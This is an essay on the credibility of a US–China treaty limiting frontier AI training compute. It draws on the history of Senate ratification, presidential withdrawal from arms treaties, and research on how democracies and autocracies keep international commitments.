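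President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which replaced the Moscow Treaty, on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and in several respects was no more demanding than the earlier treaty. But Republicans doubted that Obama had bargained hard, because he had called for a world without nuclear weapons. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have got the best deal.

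Obama offered $80 billion for modernizing the nuclear force when he submitted the treaty in May. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. He also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not restrict missile defence. Most of this was meant to win over Jon Kyl, whose judgment other Republicans were waiting for, but he withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty on the same terms, and five former Republican secretaries of state backed it in a newspaper article. The Senate approved it by 71 to 26 on 22 December, with 13 Republicans in favour.

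Other things besides the president's reputation had changed since the Senate voted unanimously for Bush's treaty in 2003. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START contained new inspection rules that gave senators more to examine. But the treaties' terms alone don't easily explain why Obama's met more opposition than Bush's.

New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it by the full five years in 2021, and Biden did not need another Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The 71 Senate votes for the treaty had therefore secured at most 15 years of limits, while the nuclear modernization programme that Obama had promised in exchange had no such end date.

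A treaty limiting training would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the new Senate, as many as a veto override would. If Republicans supported it at the same rate as New START, about 14 would vote for it and it would pass with 70 votes. An AI treaty would probably be harder for them to support than New START, which left the United States with as many warheads as Russia and required no private company to give anything up.

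### When the hawk is president

The president would not need to win as much support if he were a hawk. Goldfien (*International Security*, 2025) argues that being a hawk is an advantage mainly in democracies. A democratic leader has to convince voters that a deal with a rival is wise, and they are more likely to believe a hawk. An autocrat doesn't depend on voters, and any senior officials who can remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge the deal for themselves. The leader's own wish for agreement matters more in an autocracy, so a dove is better placed to make peace there.

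The main example is the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan had built his career on opposing communism, and Americans' approval of his Soviet policy rose when he began negotiating seriously, whereas approval of Jimmy Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev replaced his veteran foreign minister with an ally, offered concessions on inspections, and saw little need to explain himself to the Soviet public. He also understood why a hawk was useful. In July 1986 Richard Nixon advised him to deal with Reagan and not wait for someone softer, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him. He and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the Senate approved it the next year by 93 to 5. Mao Zedong had taken a similar view long before, telling Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists because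 they could do what the left only talked about.

By this reasoning, Trump could get a training limit through the Senate more easily than any Democrat, because few senators would suspect him of wanting to slow American AI for its own sake. However, in the model by Kreps and colleagues, a president can also be too hawkish to make any deal, because he rejects even the smallest cut that the rival would accept. Trump's public statements put him in that group. If he changed his mind, Beijing would learn a good deal from the change.

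Goldfien's other case, the peace between Egypt and Israel, also paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. Because both cases succeeded, they can show how the pairing helped but not how often it fails. The labels "hawk" and "dove" also fit AI awkwardly, since a politician may be tough on China and very frightened of superintelligence. Such a politician might make the best endorser, because nobody could attribute the endorsement to softness towards Beijing.

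### A limit that survived without the Senate

The United States has kept to one important arms limit, a ban on nuclear testing, for decades after the Senate refused to approve it. Its last nuclear test was on 23 September 1992. Congress had attached a testing moratorium to an energy and water spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October although he opposed the moratorium. The bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he was a month away from an election.

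The law stopped all nuclear tests for nine months. It then permitted up to 15 more before the end of September 1996, after which it banned testing unless another country tested. President Clinton carried out none of the 15. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Republican leaders held it back for two years and then called a vote at short notice. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. At the same rate of Republican support, an AI treaty would get about 59 votes in the new Senate.

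By then the 1992 law's ban on testing had also lapsed, because India and Pakistan had tested weapons in May 1998. Clinton and his successors still conducted no nuclear tests, although no statute or ratified treaty barred them from doing so.

The United States had its own reasons to stop testing nuclear weapons. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so a worldwide halt preserved an American lead in knowledge. Congress also paid the weapons laboratories to check old warheads with computers and non-nuclear experiments, which made test explosions less necessary. A fixed ceiling on training computation, by contrast, would let China catch up, and companies have no obvious way to get the benefits of a larger model without training it. The testing record suggests that a limit without legislative approval can last a long time if it suits the country that keeps it, but gives much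 less reason to expect this of a limit that requires the country to give up more every year.

The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did harm. China signed the treaty on the same day as the United States and has not ratified it either. Russia did ratify it, but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said three days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin had his officials draw up proposals for possible Russian test preparations the same week. If the Senate had approved the treaty and it had come into force, Trump would have had to withdraw from it before he could lawfully test.

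### How long approval takes

Kelley and Pevehouse studied 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and the Senate had to approve. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, and the Senate took about two more to approve it. But in 2003 a set of treaties admitting new members to NATO went from signature to approval in about two months, while the longest wait in the Senate was 41 years. About a quarter of the treaties never completed the process.

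Opposition explains only some of the delay. The Senate has limited time for debate, and senators and presidents often prefer to use it for domestic laws that voters will notice. A group too small to defeat a treaty can still threaten to use up that time. Presidents with more allies in Congress are slower to submit treaties, apparently because they would rather use that support for other things. The model predicts a delay nearly three years longer when the president's party holds 50% of the seats than when it holds 35%. Treaties that need a new domestic law to carry them out, as a training limit almost certainly would, take about 40% longer to get through the Senate.

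Other countries have similar delays. Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson (2013) studied bilateral treaties that protect foreign investors and found that ratification took longer where the executive faced stronger constraints at home. The constraints that make a promise hard to reverse therefore also make a rival wait longer to learn whether it will be ratified.

An AI treaty might move faster than these figures imply. Kelley and Pevehouse leave out two-country treaties such as New START, which took eight and a half months from signature to approval. They also explain that ordinary treaties get little attention because they rarely affect elections, but AI was a major issue for many voters in November 2026. Still, a two-country arms treaty can also take much longer. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, and the Senate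 didn't approve it until 1990, when the vote was 98 to 0.

### Whether AI can wait for the Senate

A limit on computation weakens while it waits for a legislature's approval, whereas a warhead limit means much the same thing four years after negotiators agree on it. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year, as in the earlier illustration, then after an average wait of 3.8 years a developer under the ceiling could build a model that would have needed 14 times as much computation when the leaders signed. Even New START's wait of eight and a half months would weaken the ceiling by a factor of about 1.6, and that wait is longer than Finke's estimate of the American lead over China.

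The wait for ratification could also do harm by speeding up the race for a year. Once both governments had signed, each would know that its largest training runs might soon be illegal, and developers would have a strong reason to finish those runs before the treaty took effect.

The two leaders could promise to observe the limit until the Senate votes. Beijing would then have to rely on the president's word during the months when an American breakout would be most tempting, and the Senate might resent being asked to approve something already in force. The treaty could also leave the ceiling to a joint technical body and have senators vote only on the inspections, the duration and the rules for changing the ceiling. Such a treaty would stay useful for longer, but senators would give up control over the ceiling, which matters most to the companies, and the treaty's endorser would probably demand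 more in return.

Slow approval gives a rival evidence of commitment that a deal passed in a week does not. If a limit survives a year of hearings, leaks and lobbying, and perhaps an alarming new Chinese model, the Chinese government has seen American politicians keep supporting it when they had an excuse to abandon it.

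## How a later government can leave

The two-thirds Senate vote protects a treaty less than Beijing might expect, because American presidents have repeatedly ended treaties without asking the Senate again. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but has no rule about leaving one. A president would therefore find it much easier to abandon a training treaty than to win approval for one.

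### Presidents who left on their own authority

In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and end the US defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave after a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval. A district judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. In December 1979 the Supreme Court, without hearing argument, ordered that the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, be dismissed.

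The justices disagreed about the reason. Four thought this was a political question, which the president and Congress had to settle themselves. Lewis Powell thought the members had sued too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Only William Brennan wrote that Carter had the power to act, and he relied on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments, which few treaties involve. The Court has never ruled that a president may leave a treaty without Congress's approval, but the Taiwan treaty ended on schedule and later presidents have followed Carter's example.

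George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon had signed in 1972. He argued that it hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. The exit took effect six months later, and a court dismissed a lawsuit against it by 32 members of the House. In response to the exit, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force.

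Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, gave notice in February 2019 and left in August. In 2020 Trump also left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

China's rules for joining and leaving treaties are more symmetrical on paper. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress both ratifies treaties and decides whether to abrogate them, though the party leadership controls both decisions.

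### Congress's attempts to control the exit

Congress tried to slow the US exit from Open Skies. A December 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice to the treaty's other members. The administration ignored the waiting period and gave notice on 22 May 2020. In September, Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion that the 120-day rule unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power over treaties. The United States left the treaty on 22 November.

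If the administration had notified Congress in May and waited those 120 days, it could not have given notice abroad until mid-September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. By then Joe Biden, who had criticised the decision to leave, was president and could have cancelled the notice. Instead, the United States had already left the treaty when he took office, and he decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations.

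The law Congress passed in December 2023 on leaving NATO is much stronger. It forbids the president to withdraw unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it, and it bars him from spending money on an unauthorised exit. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state.

The NATO law deals with Powell's objection in the Goldwater case, because Congress has now taken a formal position. But a court might still call the dispute political, or decide that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. The Justice Department's opinion on Open Skies shows how a president would probably defend himself. If Congress put a similar rule in a training treaty, Beijing could expect it to hinder and delay a president, but could not count on it to stop him.

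A separate statute capping AI training would be a stronger safeguard, because withdrawing from a treaty does not repeal a law. The statute would have to apply whether or not the treaty was in force, or it would lapse as soon as the president withdrew.

Even if a statute sets the limit, a president might not enforce it. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he told the Justice Department not to enforce a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and Americans went on using it. A company that trained above the limit because a president had promised not to enforce it would run some risk of prosecution under a later president. Its directors might accept that risk if they expected the model to make them very rich.

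### Loosening a limit without leaving

A government can also stay in a treaty and reinterpret its terms. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow, 1989) describes how the Reagan administration tried this with the ABM Treaty. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Its negotiators knew that lasers and other devices might one day replace interceptor missiles, so they added a statement about systems using "other physical principles".

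In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, much of it in space. As the research advanced, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty began to constrain it. In October 1985 the administration adopted a new interpretation, in which the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered only the technology of 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space but not deploy them.

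Most of the senior American negotiators rejected this account of what they had agreed to. Paul Nitze was the only one who supported it, and also the only one working for the Reagan administration. Senator Sam Nunn, who had read the secret negotiating record, called the new interpretation historically inaccurate. The Soviet Union condemned it as an attempt to subvert the treaty.

The administration's legal argument affected every other treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in March 1987 that they consent to the treaty itself, "irrespective of the explanations" they receive. Under this argument, a president could describe a treaty one way to win votes and a later president could apply it differently. Koplow argues that this is unconstitutional, because an interpretation the president and Senate shared when the Senate approved the treaty becomes part of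 American law, and neither can change it alone.

Congress won this dispute in practice. The administration maintained that its interpretation was correct but said it would observe the stricter one as a matter of policy. Congress then limited spending to a list of tests that everyone agreed were legal under the stricter interpretation. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and Senate understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the original, stricter interpretation of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

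Cutting off money worked because the government was paying for the tests. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so Congress could not rely on refusing funds to stop a president from reinterpreting a training limit.

The wording of a training limit would also be easy to dispute. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10^26 operations without defining what counts as training. A developer spends 9 × 10^25 on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. It also spends 2 × 10^26 running an older model to produce practice material for the new one. The developer is within the limit if only pre-training counts, but has used 3.8 times the limit if everything does.

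The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, had a gap of this kind. American negotiators wanted to restrict "heavy" Soviet missiles, but the Soviet side refused to define the word, so the Americans issued their own definition in a unilateral statement. The Soviet Union soon deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than any earlier light missile and smaller than the existing heavy ones. The deployment contradicted the American statement but did not violate the agreement. Some members of Congress felt that the Nixon administration had misled them, although Koplow notes that its officials had never claimed that the Soviet Union accepted the definition.

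### Promises with less legal weight

A later president has even less to undo if his predecessor never asked the Senate to approve the agreement. Barack Obama treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, so it did not need Senate approval. Congress had given itself a chance to vote against the deal, but Senate Democrats blocked the vote with a filibuster. Months before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

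Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again. American officials said they could not give one. The talks failed for other reasons too, but Iran's demand shows that a rival can take the risk of a later withdrawal seriously enough to make a guarantee against it a condition of the next agreement.

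The Paris climate agreement, which Obama also joined without the Senate, had a better exit clause. No country could give notice in the first three years, and leaving then took another year. Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. When Trump began a second exit in January 2025, the three years had long passed, so he had to wait only one. The clause therefore kept the United States in the agreement for most of one presidency, but it could not settle a longer disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

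The closest American precedent for a rule on frontier training is Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the finished model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and size.

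Even these reporting duties did not last long. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order. A foreign government reading that platform would have known that the order's survival depended on one election.

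### How long each kind of agreement lasts

These cases are memorable because the exits were controversial, so they may make US exits seem more common than they are. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) studies 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and finds that treaties last longer than executive agreements. Only about 5% of the agreements were treaties. Nyarko counts an agreement as over when it disappears from the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force.

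The method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. Its central quantity is the hazard, roughly the chance that an agreement which is still in force will end in the coming year. The model has the form:

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b × treaty + other factors)

Here "treaty" is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and b measures the difference between them. A negative b means that treaties are less likely to end. The other factors include the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, and how much support he had in the Senate.

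For a typical agreement from 1982, Nyarko estimates a 15% chance that it had ended by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. If the risk was constant over those 30 years, it was about 0.5% a year for a treaty and 2.3% for an executive agreement. The gap was slightly wider when the president had little support in the Senate. A treaty's yearly risk was then about 27% of an executive agreement's, compared with 31% when he had more support. This would make sense if presidents go through a difficult ratification only for promises they mean to last, but Nyarko treats the result as preliminary evidence.

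Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that the study does not account for how long the parties wanted each agreement to last. Many executive agreements arranged sales of surplus American crops for a few years at a time. Such an agreement disappears from the list when the sales are complete, and the two governments often sign another. In a separate sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date and to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably.

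This is a serious objection to the 15% and 50% figures, because some of the gap must reflect planned endings. The subjects that presidents choose for treaties also affect the comparison. About 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, and few governments later want to stop exchanging fugitives. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so very few treaties resemble a training limit. Nyarko adjusts for subject, but a security agreement that the president chooses to send to the Senate probably differs from the other 99% in more than its legal form.

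Koremenos also argues that a planned end can make a promise more believable. In 1962, coffee-producing countries had to agree on export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the deal was temporary, and they revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Every member could accept its quota for a few years, whereas a permanent deal would have given the growing producers a reason to cheat.

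AI changes faster than the coffee trade, so Koremenos's argument favours a short training limit that the parties expect to renew. Finke recommends a similar agreement, which would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing the ceiling. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But as with an expiring statute, no limit remains if the parties fail to agree. A government might expect to gain from the race that followed, especially if it had moved ahead in the meantime, whereas a coffee exporter that refused to renew would lose the higher prices.

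### How much notice a rival needs

Nyarko notes that about 70% of the agreements in one random sample contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a member leave early. The law professor Oona Hathaway has argued that a president would find it harder to leave an agreement that both chambers of Congress had approved than to leave a treaty, but a president could use a withdrawal clause to leave either kind lawfully.

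Arms treaties usually allow a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The country decides for itself whether that has happened, so the clause mainly requires it to give a reason in public. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and New START required only three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets, was stricter: no country could leave before the end of 1936, a country had to give two years' notice, and one country's departure ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which let it leave on the earliest possible date.

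A later government might still leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, the main international agreement on treaty law, a member generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can be an exception, and Finke suggests that a country outside the agreement catching up with its members might qualify. Even if leaving were illegal, no court could make the United States or China switch off its chips.

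Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. Finke considers a country that never signed and has been well behind, but now has enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need time to leave the agreement and resume training before that country overtakes them. If the ceiling is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run, the time they have depends on how fast anyone can build such a data centre. The fastest completed build took about four months, so that is the cautious choice.

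That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. Finke would change it if construction became faster, and would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Between two members, notice has a different purpose, which is to let both resume training at the same time. If Washington gave notice, Beijing would want enough time to get its own chips and staff ready. Four months may be too little for the country that is behind. The United States could resume without building anything, because it would already have data centres full of chips running existing models. At the rate in the earlier example, 50,000 chips could finish a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations four weeks after the notice expired.

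A government can also prepare to leave before it tells anyone. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after it left the INF Treaty, which had banned such tests. A developer could likewise collect the data, write the software and rehearse on smaller models without breaking the ceiling. Notice would protect a rival better if the agreement also restricted some of these preparations, or if inspectors could stay until the notice period ended.

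Four months' notice would at least prevent an American president who had just lost an election from completing a withdrawal. Only about 11 weeks separate the election from the inauguration, so the successor would take office before the notice expired and could cancel it. A president who gave notice in the summer before the election could still finish in time, as Trump did with Open Skies. A year's notice would prevent that too, but it would also make the members slower to respond to the outsider that worries Finke.

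The agreement should also specify whether a government that cancels its notice of withdrawal must restart the notice period if it later decides to leave. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

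Bilateral investment treaties keep some duties in force after a government leaves. When Bolivia ended its treaty with the United States in 2012, existing investments kept their protection for another ten years, according to *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper?* (McWard and Park, 2024). An AI agreement might similarly give inspectors access to a member's large data centres for two years after it left. The limit on training would end, but the rival would still receive information from inspections. Investors can sue a government that ignores its remaining duties, but Beijing would have no comparable way to compel Washington.

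### Whether elections make democracies unreliable

The chance that an election will bring in a leader who wants to leave is the most ordinary form of the type shift problem. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue that it makes democracies worse partners. Governments change regularly, and each new one answers to different supporters. Organised interests can also gain control of a policy that most voters don't follow closely. Gartzke and Gleditsch measure reliability by whether states came to their allies' aid in war, and conclude that democracies did so less dependably. They also suggest that democracies gain the most from making promises formal, because their informal ones are weak.

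Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They recorded when a new leader drew support from different groups at home than the previous leader had, then checked whether the country kept its alliances. Such a change made autocracies, but not democracies, more likely to break an alliance early.

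The two studies measure different things. Going to war for an ally requires a government to take new action and accept heavy losses, and it may need its legislature's approval. Keeping an alliance in force usually requires it only to leave the treaty alone. A training limit that is already law is more like an existing alliance, since it stays in force if nobody acts, so the result of Leeds and colleagues seems the better guide. It is still imperfect, because an alliance requires little of a government in most years, while a training limit restricts the leading companies every day and benefits a rival.

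Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* (2015) that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking their word and therefore write alliances with weaker obligations. Their evidence comes from alliances signed between 1815 and 2003. Beijing might read an American training limit full of conditions as a sign that the president took it seriously, though such a limit would also restrain him less.

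More recent research suggests that domestic institutions matter less. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that alliance reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to break the promise. If that holds for AI, a sudden technical lead would endanger a training limit in democracies and other states alike, and both would look trustworthy while conditions were stable.

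In a working paper, McWard and Park study investment treaties that developing democracies sign to reassure foreign companies about future governments. They find that right-wing presidents used the treaties to bind left-wing successors, while left-wing presidents used them to bind their own parties. Treaties signed under favourable political conditions ended sooner than those signed under less favourable ones. Like Nyarko's comparison of presidents with more and less Senate support, this suggests that a limit that was hard to pass may last longer, although neither study looked at promises between military rivals.

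When governments alternate, a limit's chance of surviving depends heavily on whether a president can end it alone. Suppose, for example, that each presidential election has a 50% chance of bringing in the other party, and that a president from that party would want to drop the limit 80% of the time. If the president can act alone, the limit has a 40% chance of ending after each election and a 22% chance of surviving three. If the president needs Congress and has the votes only a quarter of the time, the limit has a 10% chance of ending after each election and a 73% chance of surviving three.

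The risk of an American exit also affects whether China has reason to comply in the meantime. Averaged over four years, that risk is about 12% a year in the first case and under 3% in the second. In the repeated game, this caps the discount factor at about 0.88 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. A discount factor of 0.88 is high enough to sustain compliance when one-sided racing yields 5 a year, but not when it yields 50. A discount factor of 0.97 is high enough for either gain, provided that each side would notice cheating within a year.

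### Party division and America's reputation

Those numbers depend on how far apart the political parties are. In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), the political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that extreme partisanship removes advantages that democracies have usually had in foreign affairs: fairly stable policy from one government to the next, believable signals to adversaries, and commitments that allies could rely on. When the parties disagree deeply, a new government has more reason to reverse what the last one did, and voters are more willing to excuse their own side for breaking a promise.

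*The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which some British adults were prompted to think about political division in the United States. They became more sceptical of American leadership and less willing to enter future partnerships, but they did not expect the United States to abandon its existing security commitments.

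British respondents were judging an ally their country has worked with for generations, whereas a training limit would be a new promise to a rival. The part of Myrick's result about future partnerships is therefore more relevant, and it suggests that American polarization would discourage a rival from signing. Chinese officials also have more direct evidence than a survey, since they have watched the United States leave the Paris agreement, rejoin it and leave again.

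Division between the parties threatens some policies more than others. Democrats and Republicans largely agree on restricting China's access to advanced chips, and those controls have survived changes of president. Positions on AI training were less settled in late 2026, when some Republicans were working with Democrats on safety bills that Trump might not sign. If only Democrats came to support limiting AI, a Republican president would have a reason to end the limit simply because Democrats had created it. Beijing could get some warning of this well before an election by checking whether the opposition's platform promised to repeal the limit, as the Republican platform did with Biden's order.

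## What a leader can promise without a legislature

No other party can take power in China, so the US government has no opposition platform to check for plans to drop a training limit. A limit promised by the Communist Party's leaders would last as long as they wanted it to. A US president who acts without Congress makes a similar promise, but he has less power over private companies than China's leaders do and must leave office on a known date.

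### From the decision to its reversal

Under executive control, a leader decides on a policy, tells officials to carry it out, and can later tell them to stop. China's leadership and a US president both have this power, but they differ in how far it reaches and who might obstruct it.

| | China's party leadership | US president acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Senior leaders settle it in private | The president signs an order or makes a statement |
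| Power over companies | Broad, through regulators, permits and the party | Only what the Constitution and existing laws allow |
| Who could stop a reversal | Other senior leaders, if they acted together | Congress, by passing a law over his veto |
| Who could expose a breach | Mainly foreign intelligence and defectors | Congress, courts, journalists and officials who leak, as well as foreign intelligence |

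The main advantage of governing without needing a legislature's approval is speed. In July 2021 the central offices of the Chinese party and government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit organisations. When the news leaked, shares in the largest companies lost more than half their value in a day. No American president could do that to an industry. A Chinese leader who signed an AI agreement would also not have to wait for a Senate to approve it.

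But the party can reverse its policies just as fast. In November 2022 its leaders were still insisting on "zero-Covid", the policy of stamping out every outbreak. After street protests late that month, the government dropped most of the mandatory quarantine and mass testing on 7 December, despite three years of public commitment to the policy.

The same speed makes a threat to retaliate more believable. Beijing could lift its limit the day it caught the United States cheating, without waiting for a legislature to act. A rival may therefore be nearly certain that China's leaders would answer a violation, even if it doubts that they will keep a promise.

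### How China could adopt or drop a training limit

Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small group of top leaders, would almost certainly make the decision. Party commissions on technology and cyberspace could prepare it. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, could then issue the rules, while the ministries for industry and economic planning could use their influence over data centres. A regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, or a law from the National People's Congress would give the limit a firmer legal basis, but the leadership could start enforcing it before either existed.

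Chinese officials would still have to build much of the system for enforcing a training limit. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a developer doesn't release. A training limit would have to cover development inside the laboratory, where a company may spend months on a model before releasing it. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, so an instruction to civilian regulators would not automatically stop a military project. US officials would want to know whether Xi had given the armed forces the same order.

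China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because, like a limit on frontier training, it targeted buildings full of computers. It shows that an order from the top doesn't end an activity everywhere at once. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China had about 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021. After the government announced the crackdown in May, the Chinese share in the Cambridge data fell to zero by July, but it was back to about 22% in September. The researchers suspected that some miners had never stopped and had only hidden their location. Frontier training needs far more expensive equipment, which should make it easier to police.

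Beijing also gives companies instructions that it doesn't publish. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Regulators could use the same kind of private instruction to tell two or three favoured developers to ignore a published limit that officially remained in force.

If China's government dropped a limit on frontier AI training, few people in the country would have both a reason to resist and the power to do so. AI companies would welcome the change, and so would local governments that had paid for data centres. Scientists who worried about the risks could argue against it but couldn't block it. Putting the limit into law would add little protection. When Xi wanted to remove the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, the National People's Congress agreed by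 2,958 votes to 2.

That vote does mean that Xi may be in office to keep a promise long after Trump has gone. Suppose, for illustration, that Xi has a 5% chance of leaving office each year, that his successor would drop the limit, and that Xi has a 3% chance each year of changing his mind. The limit then has a 72% chance of lasting four years. If the chance that he changes his mind is 10% a year, that falls to 53%. In the earlier example, an American limit that a president could end alone had a 60% chance of surviving each election. Whether the Chinese or the American promise looks safer depends almost entirely on how likely Xi seems to change his mind, and outsiders have very little evidence about that.

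### What research on regime types adds

Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to predict which pairs of governments would cooperate most easily. Leaders differ in how well they can bind themselves, how much a failed policy hurts them, and how easily they can adjust when conditions change. The model predicts that two democracies or two autocracies will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Records of day-to-day dealings between states fit the prediction.

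This evidence is discouraging for the United States and China, which are a mixed pair. One possible explanation is that voters would punish an American president for a failed agreement at the next election, while the Chinese government would have fewer institutions making it keep its promise. However, most of the cooperation in such records is far less demanding than a training limit, and a general tendency can't rule out a deal between two particular governments. The United States and the Soviet Union were also a mixed pair, and they signed several arms treaties.

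In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared autocracies by whether leaders answer to anyone, how freely they can change policy, and how much outsiders can see. They found that single-party governments cooperate more than military governments or governments built around one person. A ruling party has procedures and senior members with interests of their own, which can partly substitute for a legislature.

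Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, studied whether governments keep agreements as well as whether they sign them. Most kinds of autocracy differed little from democracies on either. The exception was "bossism", in which a party rules but one person dominates it. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other governments seemed to know this, because every type of regime was more likely to sign with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply afterwards.

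Under this classification, a lot depends on whether China is still ruled by its party or is now ruled by Xi personally. In the 1990s and 2000s, China's top leaders shared power and handed it over on a rough timetable. Xi has ended that arrangement, and many specialists now describe his rule as personal. If they are right, the favourable findings about single-party states are based partly on a China that was governed differently. An American negotiator would learn more from finding out whether anyone in the Politburo can still tell Xi he is wrong than from counting the treaties China has kept since 1980.

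Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, finds that two party-dominated autocracies get into military disputes about as often as two democracies do. This supports the idea that a strong party can restrain a ruler, but the finding is about the use of force between similar governments, so Washington can't learn much from it about a Chinese promise on AI.

### Letting outsiders do the enforcing

A government that lacks strong checks at home can try to rely on checks from abroad. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) uses this idea to explain why a government with a violent recent past would give the court the power to prosecute its own leaders for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

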